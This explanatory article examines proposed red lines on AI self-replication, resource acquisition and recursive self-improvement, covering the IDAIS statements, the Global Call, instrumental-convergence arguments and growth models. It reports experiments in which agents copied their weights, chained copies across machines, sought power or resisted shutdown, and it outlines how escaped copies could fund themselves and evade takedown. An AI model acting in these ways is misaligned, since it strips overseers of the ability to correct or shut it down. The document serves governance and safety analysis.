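# Red lines on autonomous replication, self-improvement and resource acquisition by AI systems

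## What are these red lines, and what do the terms mean?

A red line for artificial intelligence (AI) is a limit that an AI system or its developer must not cross, whatever the benefit, and the response to crossing it is fixed in advance. Some proposed red lines concern weapons or cyberattacks. Others concern AI systems that copy themselves, gather money and computers, or build better versions of themselves without a person's permission. One wording of the limits on copying and improvement comes from the second of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), where scientists from China and the West met in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval ...".

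Red lines for AI are modelled on arms control. The treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines ban those weapons outright, whereas most safety regulation accepts a risk and tries to keep it small. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the AI debate partly to those treaties. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that began at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, similarly defines red lines on its web page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l'IA*, as prohibitions on uses or behaviours too dangerous to allow in any circumstances. A ban on AI replication depends heavily on how its terms are defined, because ordinary computers copy software all the time, whereas a landmine is an object that an inspector can recognise.

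### What counts as a copy

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers called weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as capturing what the model has learned. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone who has the file can run a copy of the model, but they need suitable hardware, usually specialised chips in a data centre, and a program that feeds the model inputs and calculates the outputs. "Computing power", or "compute", means the supply of these chips and time to run them.

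An agent is an AI model connected to software tools so that it can carry out many steps by itself, such as running commands, opening web pages or sending messages. Engineers call the connecting software a harness and the written instructions given to the model a prompt. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) treats the weights, but not the prompt, as part of the model, because developers change the weights while building it and usually leave them fixed afterwards. Copying a model therefore means copying its weights, while copying a working agent also requires a harness and a prompt.

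The experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) required an agent to install the model weights, the software that runs them and the harness on a second machine. The researchers counted an attempt as successful only when the new copy answered requests. The smaller models ran on a single data-centre chip and the largest on two.

The same experiments produced some cases that are hard to classify. In most successful runs the agent copied the weights from the first machine, but in a few it downloaded the same weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models. This produced an identical copy, although no file left the original computer. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could not transfer themselves because their developers keep the weights on their own servers, so the researchers had them install the weights of Qwen, an openly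 published model. Strictly, that is one AI system installing another. The Beijing text would apply to some such cases, since it also covers the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities", but Qwen did much worse than Opus 4.6 on the same task, so installing it arguably falls outside that wording too.

In a looser case, an agent could copy its harness, prompt and stored notes to another server, but no model weights, and go on calling the same company-hosted model over the internet. A second agent would then be running, but the company could stop it by closing the account. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide whether this counts as replication.

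### The three behaviours

*Autonomous replication* means that an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on other computers without human approval or help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of general-purpose AI, cites a laboratory study in which a model copied code and weights to new servers when it had the opportunity. The files were presented to the model as its own. Replication also requires the copy to run, and an agent outside a laboratory would have to find a machine for it.

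*Resource acquisition* means that an AI system gains money, computing power, accounts, access or influence beyond what its task and permissions allow. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026), which tests models as administrators of a simulated server, gives the examples of an agent that diverts computing time from other programs and one that siphons off funds to buy cloud credits. The test measures how far an agent exceeds the minimum resources and permissions its task requires. That minimum is hard to determine. The AI models used as judges tended to flag too much, and the researchers had to rewrite the judges' instructions and correct the results against human ratings.

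Replication and resource acquisition overlap, since a copy needs a computer to run on. *Autonomous replication and adaptation*, a researcher's attempt to describe a danger level for language-model agents, combines acquiring resources, making copies and adapting to new obstacles in a single threshold.

*Recursive self-improvement* (RSI) is a process in which AI builds more capable AI, which then does the same. For example, an AI system might design a new training method, write the code, run the training and hand the next round to the resulting model. In TechRadar's *You would be able to say to it*, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic describes the end point as a person telling a system "Make a better version of yourself" and the system doing the rest alone. Under the Beijing wording, building a more capable successor is enough, even if the original system never changes its own weights.

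Sources differ on how little human involvement recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* reserves the term for AI systems that autonomously build successive generations of more powerful AI. Amar Ujala's *एआई खुद अपनी अगली पीढ़ी बनाएगा तो कौन रोकेगा* (2026), a Hindi newspaper report that draws on CNBC, uses a looser definition in which AI helps to improve its own capabilities and the improved system speeds up the next round. Whether RSI has begun depends on which definition is used. National Law Review cites one developer's own figures, which show that AI was writing more than four-fifths of the company's new code by May 2026 and that its model was leading 26 per cent of its research and development tasks by August. Those figures could satisfy the looser definition but fall well short of the stricter one, and Amar Ujala reports that OpenAI considers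 fully autonomous RSI not yet possible. A more neutral term for what the percentages measure is *AI research automation*, the share of AI development work that AI systems do themselves.

### Three kinds of rule

People use "red line" for rules that work quite differently.

A behaviour ban forbids an act. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors propose that an AI system must not break into computer systems or autonomously create copies of itself. These bans apply whether or not the act serves a human request. The Beijing scientists also use a behaviour ban for gaining power, forbidding an AI system to "take actions" that unduly increase its influence.

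A capability ban forbids building a system that has a given ability. The Beijing red line on copying and improvement is a capability ban because it concerns what a system "should be able to" do. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), also describes it as a call to prohibit the development of systems that can replicate or improve autonomously.

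A trigger threshold ties a response to a level of ability, without forbidding anything at the outset. Several AI companies have set such thresholds, usually called *capability thresholds*, in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that state what a developer will do when a model reaches them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic definition, under which reaching a threshold indicates that risk has increased under the existing safeguards and that they need to be upgraded.

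Suppose an agent can complete every step of copying itself to another machine but has never done so in months of use. Under a behaviour ban, no one has broken the rule. Under a capability ban, the developer broke it by building the agent, regardless of how the agent has behaved. Under a trigger threshold, the developer must now act, perhaps by tightening security, delaying release or stopping further training, and breaks the rule only if it fails to do so. A much weaker agent might try to copy itself unasked and fail at the first password. It lacks the ability that a capability ban or threshold would name, but a behaviour ban might cover it if attempts count.

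Actual texts mix red lines on behaviours with red lines on capabilities. The Global Call lists self-replication among its examples of red lines on AI *behaviours*, but it prohibits developing or deploying systems "capable of" replicating or significantly improving themselves without authorisation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds a similar mixture in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, where some of the items listed alongside capabilities are better described as behaviours.

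Investigators can in principle establish whether an AI system has breached a behaviour ban, but the response comes only after the breach. For replication that may be too late because, as Air and colleagues point out, responders cannot contain a spreading agent at a single point and must disable every copy. Russell and his co-authors therefore want requirements before deployment as well as penalties after a breach.

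A capability ban applies earlier, but it also covers useful systems, since transferring files, installing software and renting a server are ordinary skills for a programming assistant. It also places a heavy burden of proof on developers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the international debate as largely about capabilities, with developers having to show before release that a model lacks a specified dangerous ability. Proving an ability absent is harder than proving it present, because a model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right prompt or tools.

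The difficulty with a trigger threshold is measurement. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a trade-off between precision and relevance. A benchmark score is easy to check but may stop tracking the danger it stands for, while "autonomous self-improvement" names the danger but is hard to measure. One participant said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the underlying risk. Another worried that lines set too early could handicap beneficial development. A former researcher at a leading AI company called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". When the Institute for Security and Technology launched a research project on self-improvement, it noted that there are no agreed signals for when such behaviour should trigger closer monitoring.

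### Capability and propensity

A system's capability is what it can do if it tries, while its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Air and colleagues measured capability, since their prompts told the agents to break into the target machine and copy the model there. A high success rate does not show that the agents would do the same during an unrelated task, such as fixing a website.

Azarm and colleagues measured propensity by giving seven leading models a total of 2,800 routine administration tasks in which taking extra power might help but was unnecessary. After correction for judging errors, between 0 and about 5 per cent of each model's runs showed power-seeking, which includes resource acquisition and resistance to shutdown. When the researchers explicitly told models to seek power, the judges detected it every time, so missed detections do not explain the low rates. However, the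 rates come from one simulated setting, and propensity varies with the setting. Air and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and others in which more than half of the models tested attempted self-replication when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of servers.

Capability and propensity also call for different evidence. One clean success is enough to establish a capability, but no amount of uneventful operation can establish that a propensity is absent, especially in situations that have not yet come up. This is one reason to write a rule about capability even when behaviour so far looks good. The counterargument is that capability alone does no harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats capability, harmful propensity and a deployment environment that provides the opportunity as separate conditions for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably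 direct, correct or shut down an AI system. However, an agent with no tendency to copy itself may still do so if a person instructs it to.

### Why authorisation carries the weight

When a shop's website gets a surge of visitors, its cloud software starts more copies of the web program, rents more servers, charges them to the shop's account and shuts them down when traffic falls. AI companies run many copies of one model at once in much the same way. Agents also make copies during normal work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes delegating tasks to other agents in its definition of an AI agent, and those other agents can be further instances of the same model.

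Cloud software that copies itself and an AI agent that copies itself against its owner's wishes could use the same commands. The difference is that someone with the authority to do so set up the cloud software, capped its spending and can switch it off. A rule against self-copying that did not mention approval would outlaw much of cloud computing. Azarm and colleagues make the same distinction on a smaller scale, arguing that installing monitoring tools on instruction is fundamentally different from installing them unprompted.

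But "explicit human approval" does not specify whose approval counts. Read literally, it includes the approval of a criminal who releases a self-copying agent. Air and colleagues identify two threats, deliberate release by people and agents that replicate on their own initiative. Russell and his co-authors avoid the problem by making it irrelevant whether a human requested the copying, but they then need another way to exempt the shop's cloud software.

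It is also unclear how much one approval covers. In one of the Palisade Research experiments by Air and colleagues, a researcher gave a single prompt to an agent on one machine. The agent set up a copy on a second machine, that copy set up another on a third, and the chain reached a fourth with no further human action. The researchers had planned every step, but an office worker who tells an agent to "keep the service running" has not. Whether that instruction covers a new server, or ten, depends on limits that somebody should have written down beforehand.

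Small differences in wording also matter. The Global Call requires "authorization", whereas the Beijing text requires approval *and* assistance. An agent with standing permission to add copies of itself during busy hours, without anyone's help, could satisfy the Global Call's wording. A strict reading of the Beijing text would rule out the same agent, because it can copy itself without assistance.

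A ban on AI systems *capable* of unauthorised copying is ambiguous, because permission does not change what software can technically do. An agent that can copy itself with approval can usually also do so without it, unless an outside control stops it, such as a password it does not have or a spending limit it cannot raise. The ban could therefore require developers either to build no agent with the skills to copy itself, or to surround every such agent with controls it cannot get past. The second requirement leaves far more room for useful agents. It also makes compliance depend on the agent's surroundings as well as the agent, so testing the model alone cannot establish compliance.

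### Who sets the lines

Scientists drew the Beijing lines, and campaigners have continued to press for limits. AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which three civil society groups issued during the UN General Assembly, urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI). Companies set capability thresholds for their own models and sometimes propose wider limits. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI argued that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it can be done safely. Legislators and regulators turn some of these concerns into duties. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. States issue joint declarations, including the ministerial statement that 27 nations and the EU signed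 at the 2024 Seoul summit. Another is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", a joint statement by heads of state, to which Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*.

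## Why would copying, taking resources and self-improvement lead to loss of control?

The usual case for limiting these behaviours starts from the claim that an AI system with almost any goal will do better at it if the system keeps running, controls more money and computers, and becomes more capable. Even if the goal is harmless, a system that keeps expanding to achieve it may come to compete with people for energy, money and computing power, and it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

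### The instrumental argument

In an early version of this argument, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. Omohundro illustrated this in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, with a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't play if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to resist. A better algorithm would help in every later game, so it has a reason to improve itself. Omohundro also expected it to break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) adds that scattering the copies over many places makes losing any one of them matter less.

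Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. It holds that a few instrumental goals are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and an agent can pursue an instrumental goal without one, as people do when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

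Even an agent with a modest goal can have a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that must make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, as long as this didn't mean giving up anything it values. People own resources and can interfere, which could give the agent a reason to act against them. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom took this as a reason to fear that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligent machine is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably final.

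Bostrom attached two conditions that popular versions of the argument often leave out. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that cannot easily gather resources or turn them into something useful. Strong rivals may also affect whether expansion is worthwhile, in ways he thought nobody yet understood. Both conditions apply to an AI agent that has to rent each server from a company and hide from that company's security staff.

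### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a score, and the agent follows whichever plan earns the most reward in total, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. They defined the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to do well from there, over many possible reward functions:

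POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V\**(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V\** is the best total reward available from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect, and E is the average over reward functions. The fraction in front converts the total into a per-step rate.

Suppose each state's score is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever and receives that state's score, which averages 1/2. An agent in a room with two states can settle in the better one, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the room has more power than shutdown. The proof works by swapping scores between states. Swapping turns each reward function that makes shutdown the best choice into at least one that makes the room best, and usually more reward functions favor the room than shutdown. In an environment with one shutdown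 state and ten other places to settle, all with random scores, shutdown is best in only one case in eleven.

Turner and colleagues proved that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in such environments. They conjectured, but did not prove, that an agent would gather resources at other agents' expense. Their theorems also cover only optimal plans, whereas training produces imperfect ones. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extended the result beyond optimal plans to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. For real trained systems, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) predicts power-seeking only insofar as a system optimises the reward function its developers trained it on.

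### Objections and replies

Many things are useful to have but not worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. To test the thesis, he imagined a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random and worked out what it would rationally choose. In a one-off decision between any two actions, the random desires are equally likely to favour either one.

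Gallow did find three biases when the agent has more options or makes a series of decisions. The agent leans towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that lead to more choices later. None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. The bias towards further choices makes it more likely to play, although playing may kill it. Gallow concludes that the thesis contains "grains of truth" but is "mostly false".

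In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that agents may seek some power but doubts that they would seek a catastrophic amount. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Even most people who could get away with robbery don't do it, because they care about other things too. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power without destroying every competitor.

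Thorstad also objects to the theorems themselves. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. By the logic of the theorems, most agents should now prefer Dreamland because it contains more options. If they would, engineers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But a sensible agent might not prefer Dreamland, because it would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. In that case, counting states is a poor way to predict what agents do, and the theorems' prediction about shutdown is unsupported too.

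Other critics question individual steps in the argument. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim that a rational agent must preserve its goals, which Gallow had found the most plausible on Bostrom's list.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, replied to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's argument. Using decision trees and assuming nothing about what the agent values, he found that power is a convergent instrumental goal under several definitions. But he also proved that one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. For example, whether money or a trusted position in a government gives an agent more power may depend on what the agent is trying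 to do. This problem shrinks when an option offers nearly absolute power, which helps with almost any goal. So the instrumental convergence thesis is least informative about agents with only modest opportunities to gain power, which are the ones researchers can safely test.

These objections mainly weaken the claim that catastrophe is the default. The case for limiting unauthorised copying requires only that some agents will copy themselves in some situations, or that somebody will tell them to. Gallow's random desires are also a poor model of commercial agents, which developers train to finish long tasks. More computing time and wider permissions often help with such tasks, but the low rates of power-seeking that Azarm and colleagues measured suggest that agents seldom try to get them. Still, a rate of 1 per cent over a million tasks would mean 10,000 cases, though most might be as minor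 as an unnecessary permission.

### From one escaped model to a population

The instrumental argument concerns an agent's motives, not whether an agent that started copying itself could keep going. In November 2024 METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a route called rogue replication, in which a model's weights escape or are stolen and the model then earns money, buys computing power, spreads and resists shutdown.

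The weights must first leave the developer's control. A thief might take them, or the agent might copy them out itself, as agents have done with openly published models in laboratory tests. This may be the hardest step for a model hosted by a company, but it is unnecessary for a published model, whose weights anyone can download.

The escaped copy then has to rent or steal expensive hardware, because large models need it to run. To pay rent, it could do paid work online or commit fraud. Either way it needs accounts, and banks and online marketplaces check identities and freeze suspicious payments. Renting also exposes it to the cloud company, which can see who pays, how much hardware they rent and where they connect from. If it steals computing power instead, the machines' owners may notice that they have slowed down.

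To spread, the system repeats this with each new copy. The copies could resist shutdown without attacking anyone, simply by using many providers and keeping backups. At this stage, this fits the definition of loss of control because no single person or company can turn off all the copies.

Whether the population grows depends on two rates. Let *a* be the number of new copies that each existing copy can set up in a month, and *d* the share of copies that responders shut down in a month. Then:

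next month's copies = this month's copies × (1 + *a* − *d*)

The population grows only if *a* is larger than *d*. The cases below start with 100 copies, and all the numbers are illustrative rather than estimates. Each copy pays its own rent first, then spends what is left on the first month's rent for new copies.

| | Growing case | Shrinking case |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly rent per copy | $2,000 | $2,000 |
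| Monthly income per copy | $2,600 | $2,400 |
| New copies per existing copy (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Share shut down (*d*) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Copies after 12 months | about 314 | about 28 |
| Copies after 24 months | about 985 | about 8 |

In this model, a difference of $200 in income and ten percentage points in the takedown rate determines whether the population of copies grows nearly tenfold in two years or almost disappears. Banks therefore matter as much as security teams, because if fraud controls push income below $2,000, the copies cannot pay their rent and the population shrinks even without takedowns.

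Neither rate would stay constant. As copies multiply, the easiest ways of earning money get crowded, which lowers *a*, and the larger population attracts more attention, which raises *d*. The population would stop growing once the two rates were equal. Takedowns may also come in bursts. If one cloud company hosted 90 per cent of the copies and blocked them all, the growing population would fall from 314 to about 31 and need roughly two years to recover. A population spread across many providers would avoid that setback.

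A population of copies could also grow without causing a catastrophe. Three hundred copies on rented servers, each earning a little more than its rent, might do about as much harm as a fraud ring. They would threaten society at large only if their numbers became enormous or if each copy could do something very dangerous, such as disable a power grid. The model also has no term for motive. A population that a criminal launches grows by the same arithmetic as one that an agent starts by itself, so this part of the threat does not depend on how the philosophical dispute over instrumental convergence is resolved.

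### The self-improvement loop

A more capable AI system can do AI research faster, which brings the next gain in capability sooner. But the easy ideas run out, so each gain takes more research than the last. Whether self-improvement accelerates depends mostly on how much each gain speeds up the research that follows.

Suppose each doubling of capability makes research *s* times as fast, and the next doubling requires *h* times as much research. The next doubling then takes *h*/*s* times as long as the last. In the illustrative cases below, the first doubling takes 12 months and *h* is 1.5, so each doubling requires 50% more research than the one before.

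If *s* is 1.2, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the previous one. The first four take 12, 15, about 19 and about 23 months, or nearly six years in total. Progress slows down even though AI is speeding up research the whole time.

If *s* is 2, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The first four take 12, 9, about 7 and about 5 months, less than three years in total. The formula implies an unlimited number of doublings within the first 48 months, which is impossible. Something would slow the process before then, such as the supply of chips and electricity or experiments that take a fixed time to run. The model cannot predict how much capability the loop would add before that happened.

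The share of research that AI does is a poor guide to *s*. One developer reported that its model led 26 per cent of research and development tasks. If the tasks were equally long and AI finished its share instantly, the other 74 per cent would take as long as before, so the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

The instrumental argument is weaker for self-improvement than it first appears. Omohundro warned that a change which subtly altered a system's goals would look terrible by its current goals, so the system would have reason to think hard before changing anything. Gallow adds that enhancement may leave more to chance, because the agent cannot know what it will choose afterwards. An agent might therefore prefer not to build a successor if it could not guarantee that the successor would share its goals. But companies have their own reasons to build better models, so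 the self-improvement loop can continue even if no AI system pursues improvement for its own ends.

### How the three reinforce each other

Each behaviour makes the others easier. Better models could earn more per copy and hide more skilfully, which would raise *a* and lower *d*. In the table's shrinking case, an improvement that raised income from $2,400 to $2,800 would lift *a* from 0.20 to 0.40, and the same takedown effort would no longer be enough to keep the number of copies falling. More copies can look for money or do research in parallel. Copies need money and computers to run, and AI research needs them for experiments.

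The links between the three behaviours are not equally strong. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one, and it usually needs many closely connected chips, so even thousands of copies scattered over small rented servers would struggle to do it. Scattering makes the copies harder to shut down, but it also makes self-improvement harder. The behaviours would reinforce each other most directly inside an AI company, where agents already work close to the weights, the research code and the large computers. An agent there that took more computing time than it was allowed could use it for research without having to earn money or escape.

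### Why advocates want limits before harm appears

The growth model above assumed that responders shut down a fixed share of copies, but real teams have limited staff and time. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the number of copies grows by 30 per cent a month and responders can disable at most 60 a month. If they start when there are 100 copies, 30 new ones appear in the first month while responders disable 60, and the population is gone in the third month. If they start at 300, 90 new copies appear in the first month and the population keeps growing. The tipping point is 200 copies, which an unopposed population of 100 would pass in less than three months.

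An accelerating self-improvement loop has the same effect on slow institutions. In the fast case above, capability would double once during the year a legislature needs to pass a law if work on the law began at the start, but three times if work began after the third doubling.

Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, give another reason for early limits. Attempts to give AI systems good values aim to produce systems that work as intended. Zeng and colleagues argue that red lines should be imposed from outside and hold even when a system's internal safeguards have failed, so governments have to draw them before they know which safeguards will fail. Zeng and colleagues also criticise the Beijing red lines as somewhat ad hoc, because the scientists listed dangers without a theory to explain and justify the choice. Instrumental convergence provides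 a partial theory for copying and power-seeking, though its critics do not accept it.

Nobody can measure *a* or *d* for escaped agents before any escape, and estimates of *s* depend on research that has not been done yet. A strict limit set early might therefore block useful agents to prevent a population that could never have paid its rent. Supporters of early limits reply that this mistake is easier to correct than acting too late. A government can loosen a rule that proves too strict, but if responders wait for clear evidence of growth, the population may already be too large for them to handle.

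## Who has proposed such lines, and what exactly would they forbid?

Most of the wording now in use goes back to a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In October 2023 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety near Oxford. The participants called for coordinated global action against uncontrolled development of advanced AI, in a statement that CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, printed in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The group has held four more dialogues since. The second of the five, in Beijing in March 2024, produced the list of red lines that later campaigners shortened and reworded.

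### From Beijing to London

The scientists in Beijing agreed on five red lines in the IDAIS statement. The first covers copying and self-improvement, and the second covers power-seeking. The third rules out AI systems that substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, and the fourth rules out systems able to carry out, on their own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm. The fifth rules out systems able to consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they could or would cross the other four lines, since such a system might pass every test for those lines.

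About two dozen people signed, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. They included Bengio, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* shows that Hinton was new to the series. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance also signed, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did. On the second day the scientists took the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to the organisers' *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*.

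The Beijing signatories would require developers to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. An international audit would then check each country's rules, and countries whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets. Because the audit in the IDAIS text covers regulation, it would not by itself establish whether a particular model could copy itself.

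The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, addressed what should happen before a model reaches a red line, and added no new lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below these thresholds, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent experts to approve the safety case before training continued. The signatories wanted more than tests because testing gives only a coarse understanding of a model.

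Verification received far more attention in Venice than it had in Beijing. The scientists proposed international funds for research into ways to check developers' test results and, later, the claims states make to each other about their own AI projects. They named independent audits, software that keeps an audit trail, and mechanisms built into AI chips. IDAIS lists Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, among the signatories, along with Zhipu's chief scientist and a researcher from Anthropic.

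The statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 focused on deception. Its signatories wrote that some AI systems already showed both the capability and the propensity to undermine their creators' control. In response, they called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. According to IDAIS, they also wanted developers to build systems that are safe by design, rather than add safety afterwards. Yicai Global's *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC* reported that Hinton signed with more than 20 other experts. The signatories included a co-founder of the Chinese developer StepFun and a director at a Chinese state research academy. At the nearby World AI Conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improvement could lead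 to loss of control, according to *Special Edition*, a newsletter's recap of the conference.

The fifth dialogue moved away from these behaviours. The four founders and other scientists met in London in April 2026 and signed a declaration about people who misuse AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes. The signatories expected groups with very little capacity to obtain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. The declaration mentions loss of control only in its closing warning and does not mention self-replication or self-improvement.

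The London signatories also chose a different kind of rule, in which reaching an agreed level of cyber ability would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted governments and developers to agree on these levels and a legal compact to fix them, because they thought voluntary commitments were not enough. The full text, in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls on leading AI countries to build their own capacity to test models, but does not propose an international verification body like the one in the Shanghai statement. It does not withdraw the Beijing lines, but the scientists who drew those lines now considered misuse the more immediate danger and proposed the thresholds to address it.

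### The Global Call

The Global Call of September 2025 makes one demand, that governments reach an international agreement on red lines, "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The campaign's page, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, explains the urgency partly by citing a forecast from expert surveys that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet by late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

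The organisers themselves hoped for something more modest than the demand by the end of 2026: either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or the start of treaty negotiations among a group of willing states. Either step would have left the agreement itself, and any enforcement, for later.

More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Some signatories work at companies the lines would bind. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic chief information security officer Jason Clinton all signed as individuals. The organisations include Z.ai, a Chinese developer.

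The text that the signatories endorsed names no particular red line. The organisers give examples in a separate list of questions and answers, which they warn may not reflect every signatory's views. Scientists and diplomats would negotiate the definitions. Leaving the lines open probably helped to make the coalition so broad, but it means that not all 300 signatories can be counted as supporting a ban on AI self-replication.

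Two of the examples bear directly on loss of control. One is the ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without authorisation. The Global Call presents this ban as the consensus of Chinese and American scientists, but it differs from what they agreed in Beijing, as the comparison below shows.

The other example, the termination principle, would prohibit developing AI systems that nobody can immediately shut down once people have lost meaningful control of them. The organisers took it from the 2018 Universal Guidelines for AI, which require people to shut down a system when they can no longer ensure human control of it. The newer version applies earlier, at the design stage. Since nobody can shut down every copy of a model whose weights are public, a strict reading might rule out publishing the weights of advanced models, a consequence not mentioned in the example.

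Some critics thought both examples too broad, because some optimisation programs work by copying and varying small pieces of code, and some industrial control systems are meant never to switch off. Supporters replied that the copying stays inside one program, and that an operator can stop any such system with a few commands or by cutting the power. This reply is persuasive about the purpose of the lines, but their wording does not exempt these systems, and a treaty would need to state the exemption explicitly.

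The campaign reports that six workshops in five countries independently identified the same six areas of risk, including loss of control. The campaign convened the workshops itself, which weakens this as evidence of agreement. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) notes that the specific lines it records from one of the workshops, the Athens Roundtable, had notable support but not full consensus.

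### The 2026 statement on self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) was one of the Global Call's examples. On 24 September 2026, a year after the launch, two groups behind the Call, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, joined AI Safety Connect in issuing the *Statement on RSI 2026*. They asked for a common threshold for RSI, with independent verification.

This differs from a ban on systems that can improve themselves, because a threshold leaves room for AI to help with research up to an agreed point. A common threshold would stop each company from choosing a point that suits its own plans, and with independent verification the company would no longer decide alone whether it had reached that point. The people who wrote the statement and the governments they addressed would still have to agree on what to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's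 *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* is meant to help by working out thresholds and escalation procedures with developers, evaluators and government safety bodies.

### How the wordings differ

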